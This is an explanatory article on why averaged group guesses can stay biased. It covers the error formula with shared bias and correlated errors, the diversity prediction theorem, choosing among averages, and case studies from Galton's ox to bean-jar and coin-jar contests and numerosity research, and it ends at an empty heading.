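# Systematic bias in group estimates: when the wisdom of crowds fails

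## What averaging removes from a set of guesses, and what it leaves

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of the average of many people's guesses to be closer to the truth than a typical single guess. The idea goes back to the English statistician Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 that the middle guess in a contest to judge an ox's weight was off by less than one percent. Its name comes from a 2004 book by the journalist James Surowiecki. Since Galton, people have averaged guesses about jars of sweets, economic growth, elections and the dates of future inventions. The result, usually a mean or a median, is called the crowd estimate. It is often accurate, but in some cases thousands of people have missed by a wide margin, most of them on the same side, and adding thousands more guesses would have made little difference.

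The usual explanation of why crowds succeed assumes that people's errors are uncorrelated (or negatively correlated) and that people are right on average (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*). Real crowds often violate both assumptions, and a little algebra shows how each violation affects the group's estimate.

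### The error of an average

The error in a person's numerical guess has two parts. The shared bias, which some writers call systematic error, is the part that everyone in the crowd has in common. If people tend to guess 200 too low, the shared bias is −200. The noise is the part that differs from person to person and averages zero over many guessers. The symbol b stands for the shared bias, and σ stands for the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the guesses, which is roughly how far a typical guess lies from the crowd's average.

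Now average n guesses. Every guess contains the same b, so the average contains b in full. The noise partly cancels, and how far it cancels depends on whether people err together. Independence is the condition that one person's error gives no information about another's. Correlated errors tend to go the same way across people on a given question, for example because everyone has read the same newspaper. The correlation ρ (rho) measures this tendency. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when everyone misses by the same amount. The expected squared error of the average is then

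b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, and dividing it by n² gives the second term. In his lecture *Leveraging Diversity*, Scott Page writes the whole expected squared error as the squared bias, plus the variance over n, plus (n − 1)/n times the covariance.

If the true value is 1,000 and people's guesses are independent, with a shared bias of −200 and a standard deviation of 300, then one person's expected squared error is 40,000 + 90,000 = 130,000. Its square root, about 361, is a fair measure of the typical error. Averaging 100 guesses lowers the expected squared error to 40,000 + 900, for a typical error of about 202. Averaging 10,000 lowers it to 40,000 + 9, for a typical error of about 200. The first 100 guesses therefore remove nearly all the error that averaging can remove, and the next 9,900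 reduce the typical error by only about two units.

A positive ρ also sets a floor on the typical error of the average, even in a crowd with no shared bias. The table gives typical errors for a spread of 300.

| People averaged | b = −200, ρ = 0 | b = −200, ρ = 0.2 | b = 0, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | 361 | 300 |
| 10 | 221 | 255 | 159 |
| 100 | 202 | 242 | 137 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 241 | 134 |

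In the last column, each person's guesses are right on average, but the crowd's typical error still cannot fall below 134 (300 times the square root of 0.2), however large the crowd is. If the errors were independent, a crowd of 100 would have a typical error of 30.

The damage from correlation can also be measured by the number of independent people a crowd is equivalent to. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When all pairs are equally correlated, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, a hundred people are equivalent to 4.8 independent people, and a million to five. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to a panel of twelve judges whose lasting leanings correlate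 at 0.9 because they trained alike. The panel corrects those leanings about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The chance variation in its verdicts still falls to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel looks much steadier than one judge but is nearly as biased.

So independence can matter more than skill. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) credits Robin Hogarth with showing in 1978 that the benefit of averaging depends on both the judges' expertise and the correlation of their errors, and adds that less expert but independent judges can outperform smarter ones whose errors are correlated. By the formula, the average guess of ten unbiased, independent judges with a spread of 300 has a typical error of 95. For ten better judges with a spread of 200, whose errors correlate at 0.5, the typical error is 148. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that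 a crowd gains most over its members when their errors are as negatively correlated as possible, so the most useful recruit is somebody who tends to guess high when the others guess low.

Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, measured both the error that averaging removes and the error that it leaves. They showed 63 people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds each and asked how many there were. They then fitted the squared error of the average (as a proportion of the truth) with a constant plus a term that falls as 1/n, where n is the number of guesses averaged. The falling term was 0.10 at n = 1 and the constant was 0.045, so one person would typically miss by about 38 percent and the average of an endless crowd by about 21 percent. Another 62 people first did twelve practice rounds in which they learned the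 right answers. Their falling term was 0.024 and their constant was 0.003, which gives about 16 percent for one person and 5 percent for an endless crowd. On these figures, one practised guesser would typically be more accurate than the average of any number of unpractised ones.

Forecasts of world events follow the same pattern. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) studied probability forecasts from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For untrained forecasters a month before the outcome, plain averaging lowered the score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. The bias arises because a probability near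 1 has more room to err downward, so averages drift toward 0.5. Larger crowds, up to 75 people, did not eliminate the drift.

### An error on every question, or on this one only

Suppose 10,000 people guess how many beans are in a jar of 1,000, and their average is 800. The error of 200 may come from a visual bias that would make the same crowd guess too low on any jar. Or it may come from something specific to this jar, such as being deeper than it looked from where people stood, and the crowd may guess too high on the next one.

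In the formula, b is the habit, and the peculiarities of particular jars make ρ positive. An error that everyone shares on one question, but that averages to zero over many questions, adds ρσ² to the expected squared error. The remaining (1 − ρ)σ² is noise in the strict sense, private to each person. On a single jar, averaging removes the private noise and leaves a single error, the sum of the habit and the jar's peculiarity. Arbuzov points out that a momentary error shared by all the judges would act exactly like a shared bias.

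Comparing a crowd's errors across several questions can distinguish a recurring bias from one-off errors. If its errors on five jars of that size are −210, −190, −205, −195 and −200, it has a recurring bias, and adding 200 to its next estimate is a sensible correction. If they are −200, +150, −60, +230 and −120, they average zero, and someone who saw only the first error and added 200 to every later estimate would make those estimates worse on average. Past answers can therefore reveal a recurring bias in time to correct it, but they can at most indicate how large one-off errors tend to be.

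Researchers can estimate ρ in the same way, from many questions with known answers. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* describes a procedure that draws two judges at random, correlates their signed errors across 40 questions, and averages the result over 10,000 such draws. A correlation coefficient is unaffected by each judge's average error, so it would not reveal a bias of the same size on all 40 questions. Researchers have to check for that bias separately, by looking at the average error.

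Asking many people a single question doesn't settle how much error averaging will leave. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a blogger's survey that asked nearly 7,000 readers for the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is 2,486 km. Individual readers were off by 918 km on average, and the averaged guesses of pairs by 714 km. A curve fitted to the errors of larger and larger crowds implied that the error would slowly fall to zero, but the blogger had chosen a type of curve that assumes this. According to the post, if a common map projection made the distance look 100 km wrong, even an infinite crowd could be off by 100 km. Before the answer is known, the guesses show only their own spread, so a crowd clustered tightly around 800 looks the same whether the truth is 800 or 1,000.

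### The diversity prediction theorem

The formula describes what to expect over many repetitions. There is also an exact statement about any one set of guesses, which Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

squared crowd error = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses

Here the crowd estimate is the mean of the guesses, and the variance is their average squared distance from that mean. If the guesses are 600, 800 and 1,000 and the truth is 1,000, the mean is 800 and the squared crowd error is 40,000. The individual squared errors are 160,000, 40,000 and 0, which average 66,667. The squared distances from the mean are 40,000, 0 and 40,000, so the variance is 26,667. Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives 66,667 − 26,667 = 40,000, which is the squared crowd error.

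The identity follows from writing each person's error as their guess's signed distance from the mean plus the mean's signed distance from the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over everyone eliminates the cross term, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. The proof assumes nothing about how the guesses were made, so the identity holds even if they are biased, copied from one another or drawn at random. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that independence is not needed.

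Since a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members, and it is strictly smaller unless everyone gives the same answer. Measured by squared error, then, the mean does better on average than the guess of a member picked at random. But this guarantee is weak in two ways that matter for judging famous successes.

Averaging does not guarantee that a crowd's estimate will be near the truth. Davis-Stober and colleagues define a crowd as wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member, and they stress that a biased and rather inaccurate crowd can pass this test. The three guessers above pass it with an error of 20 percent.

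Averaging also doesn't guarantee that the crowd beats most of its members. Suppose four people guess 1,000, which is correct, and a fifth guesses 2,000. The mean is 1,200, so four of the five beat it. The diversity prediction theorem still holds: the crowd's squared error (40,000) equals the members' average squared error (200,000) minus the variance of their guesses (160,000). The members' average is that high only because of the fifth person's error. *Wisdom of crowds: much ado about nothing* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) describes a similar case, an economic forecast in which about 85 percent of the forecasters beat their own average. In the five-person example, a randomly chosen member is exactly right four times in five and off by 1,000 the fifth time, while the mean is always off by 200. The average miss is 200 either way, so the mean is the better choice only if one miss of 1,000 is worse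 than five misses of 200.

*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that, of two sets of guesses with the same average squared error, the more diverse one has the more accurate mean. People also misread the theorem as saying that more varied crowds are more accurate, whatever their individual errors. If the three guesses are spread out to 400, 800 and 1,200, the variance quadruples to 106,667, but the average squared individual error rises to 146,667 and the crowd's squared error stays at 40,000. Adding variety usually changes the individual errors too, so it can make the mean less accurate. In an example from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold.

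### Mean, median and geometric mean

So far, "the average" has meant the arithmetic mean, the sum of the guesses divided by their number. Two other common averages can give very different answers. For example, a group's five guesses might be 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600.

The arithmetic mean of the five guesses is 3,100 divided by 5, or 620. The median, the middle guess when all are put in order, is 400. The geometric mean is also 400. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back, which is the same as taking the fifth root of their product.

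If the highest guesser adds a zero by mistake and writes 16,000, the mean jumps to 3,500 and the geometric mean rises to 634, but the median stays at 400. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give another argument for the median: with an odd number of guessers, it is the only value that one majority thinks is not too high and another majority thinks is not too low.

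Each of the original five guesses is double the one before, so the guesses are lopsided but their logarithms are evenly spaced. Large crowds often show a similar pattern. Its smooth version is the lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high guesses whose logarithms form a bell curve. Limpert, Stahel and Abbt (2001), in *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences*, explain that many independent influences produce a bell curve when they add up and a lognormal distribution when they multiply. Someone who estimates the number of objects in a box by multiplying rows, columns and layers is also multiplying the errors in each. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed 54 estimation tasks from four experiments and found that a lognormal curve described the first guesses better than a bell curve in most cases.

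When guesses are lognormally distributed, the median and the geometric mean estimate the same value, and the arithmetic mean estimates a higher one. The size of a shared bias, and even whether there is one, therefore depends on the scale used to measure error. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measures each error as the logarithm of the guess divided by the truth, so the geometric mean's error is the plain average of the individual errors. If the truth is 400, guesses of 100 and 1,600 have log errors of −0.6 and +0.6, which cancel, but their errors on the ordinary scale are −300 and +1,200, which do not. The error formula works on either scale, but b, σ and ρ take different values.

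If the true value is 400, the median and geometric mean of the five guesses are exactly right and the arithmetic mean is 55 percent too high. If the true value is 620, the arithmetic mean is exactly right and the other two are 35 percent too low. The guesses are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which average to use.

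## Galton's ox and the classroom jars: how typical are the famous successes?

In Galton's ox contest, the mean guess was exactly right and the median was 11 lb too high. Galton did not report the mean in his original article, and a copying error led him to print the wrong median and the wrong weight.

### The Plymouth ox

The contest took place in 1906 at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Competitors bought cards for sixpence each and wrote down a guess at what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The best guessers won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787.

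Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, gave the median guess as 1,207 lb and the weight of the ox as 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 percent. He chose the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the competitors would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers in London and found that both numbers were slightly wrong. The organiser's letter gave the weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 lb, which is 1,197 lb, and the median guess was 1,208 lb. In his handwritten draft, Galton had the correct median and error (11 lb) but had miscopied the weight as 1,198 lb. These figures were inconsistent, and the published article changed the median to 1,207 lb instead of correcting the weight.

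Two weeks after the article, a reader named Hooker wrote to *Nature* to ask for the mean, which he estimated from Galton's table at about 1,196 lb. Galton replied that the mean of all the cards was 1,197 lb, which was exactly the weight of the ox, though neither man knew this.

One competitor guessed the exact weight, though some retellings say nobody did. One of these, in *Wired*, is by Erik Steiner, a Stanford geographer who later ran his own contest. Wallis points out that Galton's worksheets show a single winner at 1,197 lb, in 353rd place from the bottom, so 352 people guessed too low and 434 too high. If each guess had been equally likely to be too high or too low, a split this uneven would happen in only about one contest in 300. The crowd therefore leaned slightly high, and the mean came out right because the low guesses were further off on average than the high ones. Galton noticed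 the asymmetry and described it as though competitors had magnified their negative errors and shrunk their positive ones, but he said he did not know enough about how people judge weights to explain it. Trimming the extreme guesses from both ends, a common way to make a mean more robust, would have moved the estimate toward the median and made it worse.

The crowd was also unusually good at guessing. Half the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, within about 3 percent of the truth on either side, and their standard deviation was 62 lb, or 5 percent, so averaging had little error to remove. Galton explained the quality of the guesses by noting that the sixpenny fee discouraged jokers, the prizes encouraged effort, and the competitors included butchers and farmers, some of them expert judges of cattle. He nevertheless compared the average competitor to the average voter, who has to judge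 political issues without special training. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* ("not a voice of the people, but a voice of experts"), objected that the great majority were probably men who worked with cattle and estimated meat weights for a living. Galton argued that many of the entrants were not experts. Nobody recorded the competitors' occupations, so the dispute can't be settled, but the narrow spread of the guesses fits Perry-Coste's description better than it fits a crowd of novices.

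### Beans and coins

Jars of beans are a better test of an ordinary crowd, because few people have practice at counting beans. The most quoted example comes from the finance professor Jack Treynor. According to the economist Gary Smith in Mind Matters' *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), Treynor showed 56 students a jar of 850 beans in the 1980s. Their mean guess was 871, about 2 percent too high, and only one student came closer. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin got a mean guess of 1,151 for a jar of 1,116 beans, about 3 percent too high. The median guess for a British jar of 752 sweets was 751, according to National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*.

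Only one of Treynor's students beat the mean, largely because the students had no shared bias. If 56 people guess independently and without bias, and their guesses form a bell curve, about four of them will typically be closer to the truth than their mean. The surprising part is that students looking at a jar had no common tendency to guess too high or too low.

Treynor attributed the first result to independence. Novel Investor's *Jelly Beans and the Importance of Independent Thinking* quotes his view that, when nobody has taught people a "correct" method, most of their errors will be independent rather than shared. He supported this with a second round, in which he told the same students to allow for the air space at the top of the jar and pointed out that its plastic wall was thinner than a glass one. The mean rose to 979.2, 15 percent too high. Treynor wrote that his cautions, though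 not meant to mislead, "seem to have caused some shared error to creep into the estimates."

The second round shows that a common hint can create a shared bias. People who each study a jar alone, without a hint, can also share a bias, because the way beans look behind glass can fool them all.

Groups seem to misjudge jars of coins more than jars of beans. In *Wired*, Steiner asked people online to guess the value of a jar into which his parents had thrown their change for 27 years. Livingston (2015), in *Crowds*, reports that the coins were worth $379.54 and that the mean of 602 guesses was $596.12, which was 57 percent too high. People who said they had done some arithmetic guessed $724.81 on average, and those who made a snap judgment guessed $525.02. If those two groups made up the whole crowd, a little over a third of the people had done arithmetic, and they raised the mean by about $71.

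The median of the same guesses was fairly close to the true value, but a long tail of high guesses pulled the mean well above the median. Steiner's jar therefore counts as a failure because he used the mean. Galton's ox counts as a perfect success only by the mean, so someone who could pick the better average after learning the answer would have reported two successes.

In *Change Estimation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the physicist Chad Orzel posted a photograph of a box of his change and asked his blog's readers what it was worth. The change was worth $165.26, but the mean of 164 guesses was $83.30 and the median was $77.12. Both were about half the true value, so using the median would not have corrected the error. Orzel had first excluded two joke entries, of $12,000 and $1,000,000. Including them would have raised the mean to about $6,180 and hardly changed the median. Galton's contest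 had a sixpenny fee that kept out entries of that kind.

*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports that a much larger group also underestimated, in a study of whether auction winners tend to overpay. Bazerman and Samuelson had 419 business students in twelve classes at Boston University bid for four lots: 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips with an assigned value of four cents each, and 400 small ones at two cents each. Every lot was worth $8, which the students did not know. The closest estimate in each auction won $2, and the students received no feedback until all the auctions were over.

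The mean estimate across the four lots was $5.13, or 36 percent too low. The average winning bid was still $10.01, because the highest bid comes from one of the more optimistic bidders. Bazerman and Samuelson treated the low mean as a peculiarity of their task and expected no general bias. Orzel disagreed, citing their experiment as evidence that people systematically undervalue large collections of coins, though he thought this tendency was too weak to explain an error of a factor of two. Steiner's crowd doesn't fit a simple rule of undervaluation, because its median was about right and its mean was far too high. Later experiments with jars give a better-supported explanation of why people undercount.

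### A test for shared bias

With only a few guesses, even an unbiased crowd will miss by a fair amount, so a raw error of 10 percent is weak evidence of bias. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the guesses divided by the square root of their number, measures how far the mean of that many independent guesses would typically stray by chance from the mean of an unlimited crowd of the same kind of people. If that unlimited crowd has no shared bias, its mean is the true value, which should lie within two standard errors of the observed mean about 95 percent of the time.

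The 164 guesses from Orzel's readers had a standard deviation of $43.10, so the standard error of the mean was $3.37. The true value was $81.96 above the mean, or about 24 standard errors, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. Asking four times as many readers would have halved the standard error but left the estimate near $83.

The result shows that the crowd shared an error, but not what caused it. Orzel suggested several possible causes. The angle of the photograph made the depth of the coins hard to judge, a problem specific to that picture. He gives away his pennies, so his box held a larger share of valuable coins than most people's, and anyone judging by their own change would guess low. People may also undervalue piles of coins in general, a bias that would recur with other boxes. He also suspected that the low early guesses had influenced later readers.

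If readers copied one another, the guesses were not independent and the standard error was too small. Under the formula for correlated errors, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the typical error of Orzel's mean from $3.37 to about $22, but the mean would still differ from the truth by nearly four times the larger figure.

The same calculation works for Bazerman and Samuelson's students, even without the exact spread of their estimates. If the standard deviation was $10, which is more than any lot was worth, the standard error for 419 people would be 49 cents, and the gap of $2.87 would be almost six standard errors.

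Reia and Fontanari applied this test to four tasks that students with no training in guessing had done in Brazilian classrooms. The students estimated the number of candies in a transparent jar, the length of a paper strip, the weight of a transparent bag of beans and the number of pages in a book. The table adds the ox and Orzel's box. Its last column gives the distance between the mean and the truth in standard errors.

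| Task | Guesses | True value | Mean guess | Error | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galton's ox | 787 | 1,197 lb | 1,197 lb | 0% | 2.2 lb | 0 |
| Paper strip | 139 | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | −2% | 0.3 cm | 1.3 |
| Bag of beans | 97 | 1.75 kg | 1.91 kg | +9% | 0.08 kg | 2.1 |
| Jar of candies | 105 | 636 | 531 | −17% | 21.5 | 4.9 |
| Pages of a book | 140 | 784 | 560 | −29% | 17.0 | 13.2 |
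| Orzel's change | 164 | $165.26 | $83.30 | −50% | $3.37 | 24.3 |

Of the four classroom results, only the one for the paper strip is clearly consistent with an unbiased crowd. Reia and Fontanari calculate that an unbiased crowd would miss by at least as much as the real one did about one time in seven. For the bag of beans the probability is 3 percent, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold but would not be very surprising as the worst of several unbiased results. For the candies and the book it is less than one in a million.

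Reia and Fontanari attribute the pattern to skill. The strip was almost exactly one hand span long, a length the students probably knew, whereas few had ever had reason to count candies. They suggest that the result for the book may be poor because students no longer use printed books much. This last explanation is a guess, but they are right more broadly that people whose errors scatter evenly around the true value must, in some sense, already know a good deal about it.

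Passing the test is more informative when the standard error is small. The ox contest could have revealed a bias of 5 lb in the mean, less than half a percent, but no bias that large appeared. The bag of beans could not have revealed a bias much under 9 percent. Treynor's jar was a similarly weak test if his students' guesses were spread as widely as those for the candies and the bag of beans, with a standard deviation of about 40 percent of the mean. The standard error for 56 students would then have been about 47 beans, so a real bias of 10 percent either way could have gone undetected, and a mean within 21 beans of the truth would be partly luck.

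### Which contests people hear about

Steiner concluded from his own contest that Galton's result was "outrageously lucky", and that the same was true of other near-perfect bean-jar results. The argument is that accurate results are more likely to be retold. Guessing contests take only an afternoon to run, and teachers have run them for decades, but a crowd that lands within 2 percent of the truth usually makes a better story for a book or lecture than one that misses by 15 percent.

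Selective reporting could make crowds look much more accurate than they are. Suppose that the errors of crowds guessing at jars are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 25 percent from one contest to the next. Although that is poor performance, about one contest in ten would land within 3 percent of the truth. A hundred classrooms would produce nine or ten such results, enough to persuade readers that crowds estimate well if the failures went unreported. Choosing between the mean and the median once the true count is known would add a few more.

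There is some direct evidence that failures go unreported or get little attention. Livingston, who writes a sociology blog, announced that he would repeat Galton's study with a jar of M&Ms and his own class. The class mean was far off, mostly because one student guessed about ten times what everyone else did, and the class of about twenty was too small to dilute that guess. He mentioned the result years later, in a few sentences of a post about Steiner's coins. The second round of Treynor's jar experiment also went badly, but Smith notes that people who tell the story often leave out the assumptions that the round was meant to expose.

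Reia and Fontanari analyzed a complete record of 8,650 sets of economic forecasts from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey, without selecting good or bad ones. The mean beat every individual forecaster in only 1.7 percent of the sets and beat most of them in 66.8 percent. When they simulated forecasts with the same spread but no bias, the mean beat every forecaster in 16.3 percent of the sets and most of them in 99.8 percent. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the real forecasts were unbiased 85 percent of the time. They concluded that selective attention to successes accounts for the reputation of crowds.

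This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Unforeseen events can push all economists' forecasts of next year's output off in the same direction, whereas the beans in a jar do not change after people have guessed. So we can't use a record of economic forecasts to estimate how often jar contests succeed. The published failures may also be a selected group, since a crowd that misses by half makes a better story than one that misses by 12 percent. We also can't judge how often a crowd does well from the handful of known contests, good and bad. That requires choosing the questions before knowing how the crowd will answer them.

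### A thousand questions

For *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) chose 50 domains, such as the population of countries, the calories in foods, the weight of objects in photographs, the breeds of dogs and the winners of Academy Awards. Nearly a hundred undergraduates collected possible questions for each domain and drew 20 at random. For populations, they listed all the countries in the world and drew 20. The researchers ran pilot tests to remove questions that everyone or no one could be expected to answer, so the set isn't a purely random sample, but nobody chose a question because a crowd had done well on it.

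They recruited 1,707 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid bonuses for accuracy. The results here come from the participants who did not see other people's answers. More than a hundred of them answered each question. The crowd estimate was the median in the 20 domains with numerical answers and the most popular answer in the 30 multiple-choice domains.

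Simoiu and colleagues ranked the crowd's answer against its members' answers by how close each was to the truth. On a typical question, the crowd was at about the 65th percentile (the 66th on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones). When they ranked performance over all 20 questions in a domain, the crowd rose to about the 85th percentile.

The crowd ranked higher over a whole domain than on single questions, even though its answers were the same. On any one question, some people come closer than the crowd by luck, but few are lucky 20 times, and the crowd is steadily a little better than average. The size of the rise therefore depended on whether a domain had real experts. The crowd gained 32 percentile points in guessing retail prices, where almost nobody was consistently good, but only 13 in guessing populations, where some people reliably knew more than others.

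The percentiles also need careful reading, because the median of a set of guesses ranks at about the 50th percentile or better however biased the crowd is. If the median is too low, for example, at least half the guesses are equal to it or lower, so none of those is closer to the truth. An unbiased and independent crowd of a hundred, with guesses on a bell curve, would on average rank above the 90th percentile. The 66th percentile is less than halfway from the 50th to that level. For bell-curve guesses, it corresponds to a shared error about half as large as the standard deviation of the guesses. In Fiechter and Kornell's fitted model of untrained people judging asterisks, the shared error was larger, at about two thirds of the spread.

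How a group's estimate ranks against its members' guesses is a poor measure of its accuracy. The Brazilian students' estimate of the book's length beat 62 percent of their individual guesses but was 29 percent too low. Simoiu and colleagues report accuracy directly. Their crowd picked the right answer on 72 percent of the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would have scored 25 percent, and its numerical answers were off by 22 percent on average.

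Even that 22 percent probably understates the typical error. In six of the 20 numerical domains, people estimated a year, such as when a car was made or a film was released, and an estimate 20 years off a date in the 1950s has a relative error of only about 1 percent. If the errors in those six domains were close to zero, the other 14 must have averaged about 30 percent. That is much larger than the errors on the famous bean jars and about the same as the students' error on the book.

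## The Princeton and Santa Fe jars: a bias that can be measured and undone

A crowd's error on one jar is little help in predicting its error on another. In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) looked for a recurring error by having separate groups of people guess how many objects were in jars of very different sizes. They found one regular enough to write as a formula, which they used to correct the crowd's estimate.

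The researchers recruited 812 members of the public in Princeton, New Jersey, in 2012 and in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 2016. Each person guessed at a single jar, with no time limit. Three jars held 54, 139 and 659 gumballs, and two held 5,897 and 27,852 beads. All were about 90 percent full. The closest guess at each jar won a cash prize. The jar of 659 received 602 guesses, because the researchers also used it for an experiment on social influence, and the other four received between 36 and 69 each.

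### Two straight lines

The guesses at every jar were roughly lognormal. In the paper's *Electronic supplementary material*, Kao and colleagues tested whether the logarithms of the guesses followed a bell curve. The test rejected a bell curve for the jar of 659 (p = 0.01), where 602 guesses made even a small departure detectable, and was borderline for the largest jar (p = 0.05).

Two numbers describe a lognormal distribution: the mean of the logarithms, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. Both rose in a straight line with the natural logarithm of the true number of objects, J:

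μ = 0.87 ln J + 0.68

σ = 0.16 ln J − 0.30

Kao and colleagues fitted these lines to their own five jars. They also collected eight older sets of jar guesses, but used them only for comparison.

Half the logarithms of the guesses lie below μ, so the median guess is exp(μ). Substituting the first line for μ gives a median of about 1.97 × J^0.87. Because the power is less than 1, doubling the number of objects multiplies the median guess by only 1.83, so the median falls further behind the true number as jars get bigger.

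The mean is higher than the median because turning logarithms back into guesses stretches the high side more than the low side. If two guesses have logarithms one unit above and one unit below μ, they are 2.72 times and 0.37 times the median, and their average is 1.54 times the median. Averaging over the bell curve gives a factor of exp(σ²/2), so the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). The gap between the mean and the median grows with J because σ does.

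The table shows what the two lines imply for each jar.

| Objects | Guesses | Fitted median | Error | Fitted mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 36 | 63 | +18% | 67 | +24% |
| 139 | 51 | 144 | +4% | 163 | +17% |
| 659 | 602 | 559 | −15% | 735 | +12% |
| 5,897 | 69 | 3,770 | −36% | 6,810 | +16% |
| 27,852 | 54 | 14,500 | −48% | 35,500 | +28% |

These values come from the fitted lines, and the real crowds scattered around them. The real mean was too high for four of the five jars, and the real median was too low for four. On the fitted lines, the median is too high for jars of fewer than about 190 objects and too low for larger ones, while the mean is at least 11 percent too high at every size. Adding guessers for the 659-object jar would only bring the median closer to 559 and the mean closer to 735.

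The typical person undercounts a large collection, but the long tail of high guesses pushes the crowd's mean back up, often too far. This helps explain why the earlier jar contests erred in both directions. The Brazilian students, whose mean was too low for their jar of 636 candies, made guesses with a standard deviation of only 42 percent of that mean, while the lines from Princeton and Santa Fe would imply about 84 percent for a jar of that size. The students' tail of high guesses was too short to offset much of the undercounting.

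### Why people undercount

Psychologists had found the same undercounting with dots on paper. In four experiments, Krueger asked people to judge how many dots or Xs were on a sheet, and noted a "striking tendency" to underestimate. The judgments followed a power function, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed to relate a physical quantity to how large it seems. The exponent was between 0.72 and 0.78 in three of the experiments. It was 0.94 in the fourth, where people produced a quantity instead of naming a number. This higher exponent suggests that part of the undercounting arises when people turn an impression into a number. Krueger put the overall exponent at about 0.85, close to the 0.87 from the jars.

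Krueger's dots also seemed fewer when bunched together than when spread out. A jar packs its objects tightly and hides most of them behind others, so it may make the underestimation worse.

People start to underestimate at fairly small numbers. In *The Second Number-Estimation Elbow* (2019), which reports three experiments with 113 people, average estimates were about right up to about 20 dots. Above that, they fell increasingly short, growing roughly as the true number raised to the power 0.7. Most people share the bias. In *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy*, 190 of 238 people gave estimates that rose more slowly than the true number of dots.

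Weber's law offers a related explanation for the long tail of high guesses. Under this law, how easily people can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, so 10 and 20 are as easy to distinguish as 100 and 200. Piazza and Izard (2009), in *How Humans Count*, report this pattern in adults from industrial and remote cultures, in infants and in several animal species. The nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner concluded from the law that sensations grow with the logarithm of the stimulus. Dehaene (2007) built this idea into a model where each number of objects produces a noisy impression on a mental number line, and the noise follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If people convert these impressions into guesses, the guesses will be lognormal.

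Weber's law does not fully explain the guesses about the jars. It implies that their standard deviation should be a constant fraction of their mean, but on the fitted lines it rises from about a third of the mean at 54 objects to more than twice the mean at 27,852. Kao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this increase because they covered a narrower range of numbers or showed many displays to the same person, whose answers then depend on one another.

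Researchers also disagree about where the compression comes from. Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, asked 78 adults to place groups of dots on a number line, and attributed the compression to uncertainty and prior assumptions. On this view, someone who is unsure how many dots there were leans towards a number that seems usual. *Grouping strategies in number estimation extend the subitizing range* reports a pattern consistent with this: people overestimated low numbers and underestimated high ones, and the pull was stronger for high numbers, which they judged less precisely. The fitted median for the jars is also too high below about 190 objects and too low above. But each person in Princeton and Santa Fe saw only one jar, so any sense of a usual number must have come from earlier experience.

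Experience rarely corrects the bias, because people seldom learn how many things they were looking at. According to *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers*, free estimates of more than about eight dots have proved accurate on average only when people were told the right answer after every trial. Even then, a single piece of false feedback can easily upset what they have learned.

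### Nash's rival account: starting from the typical

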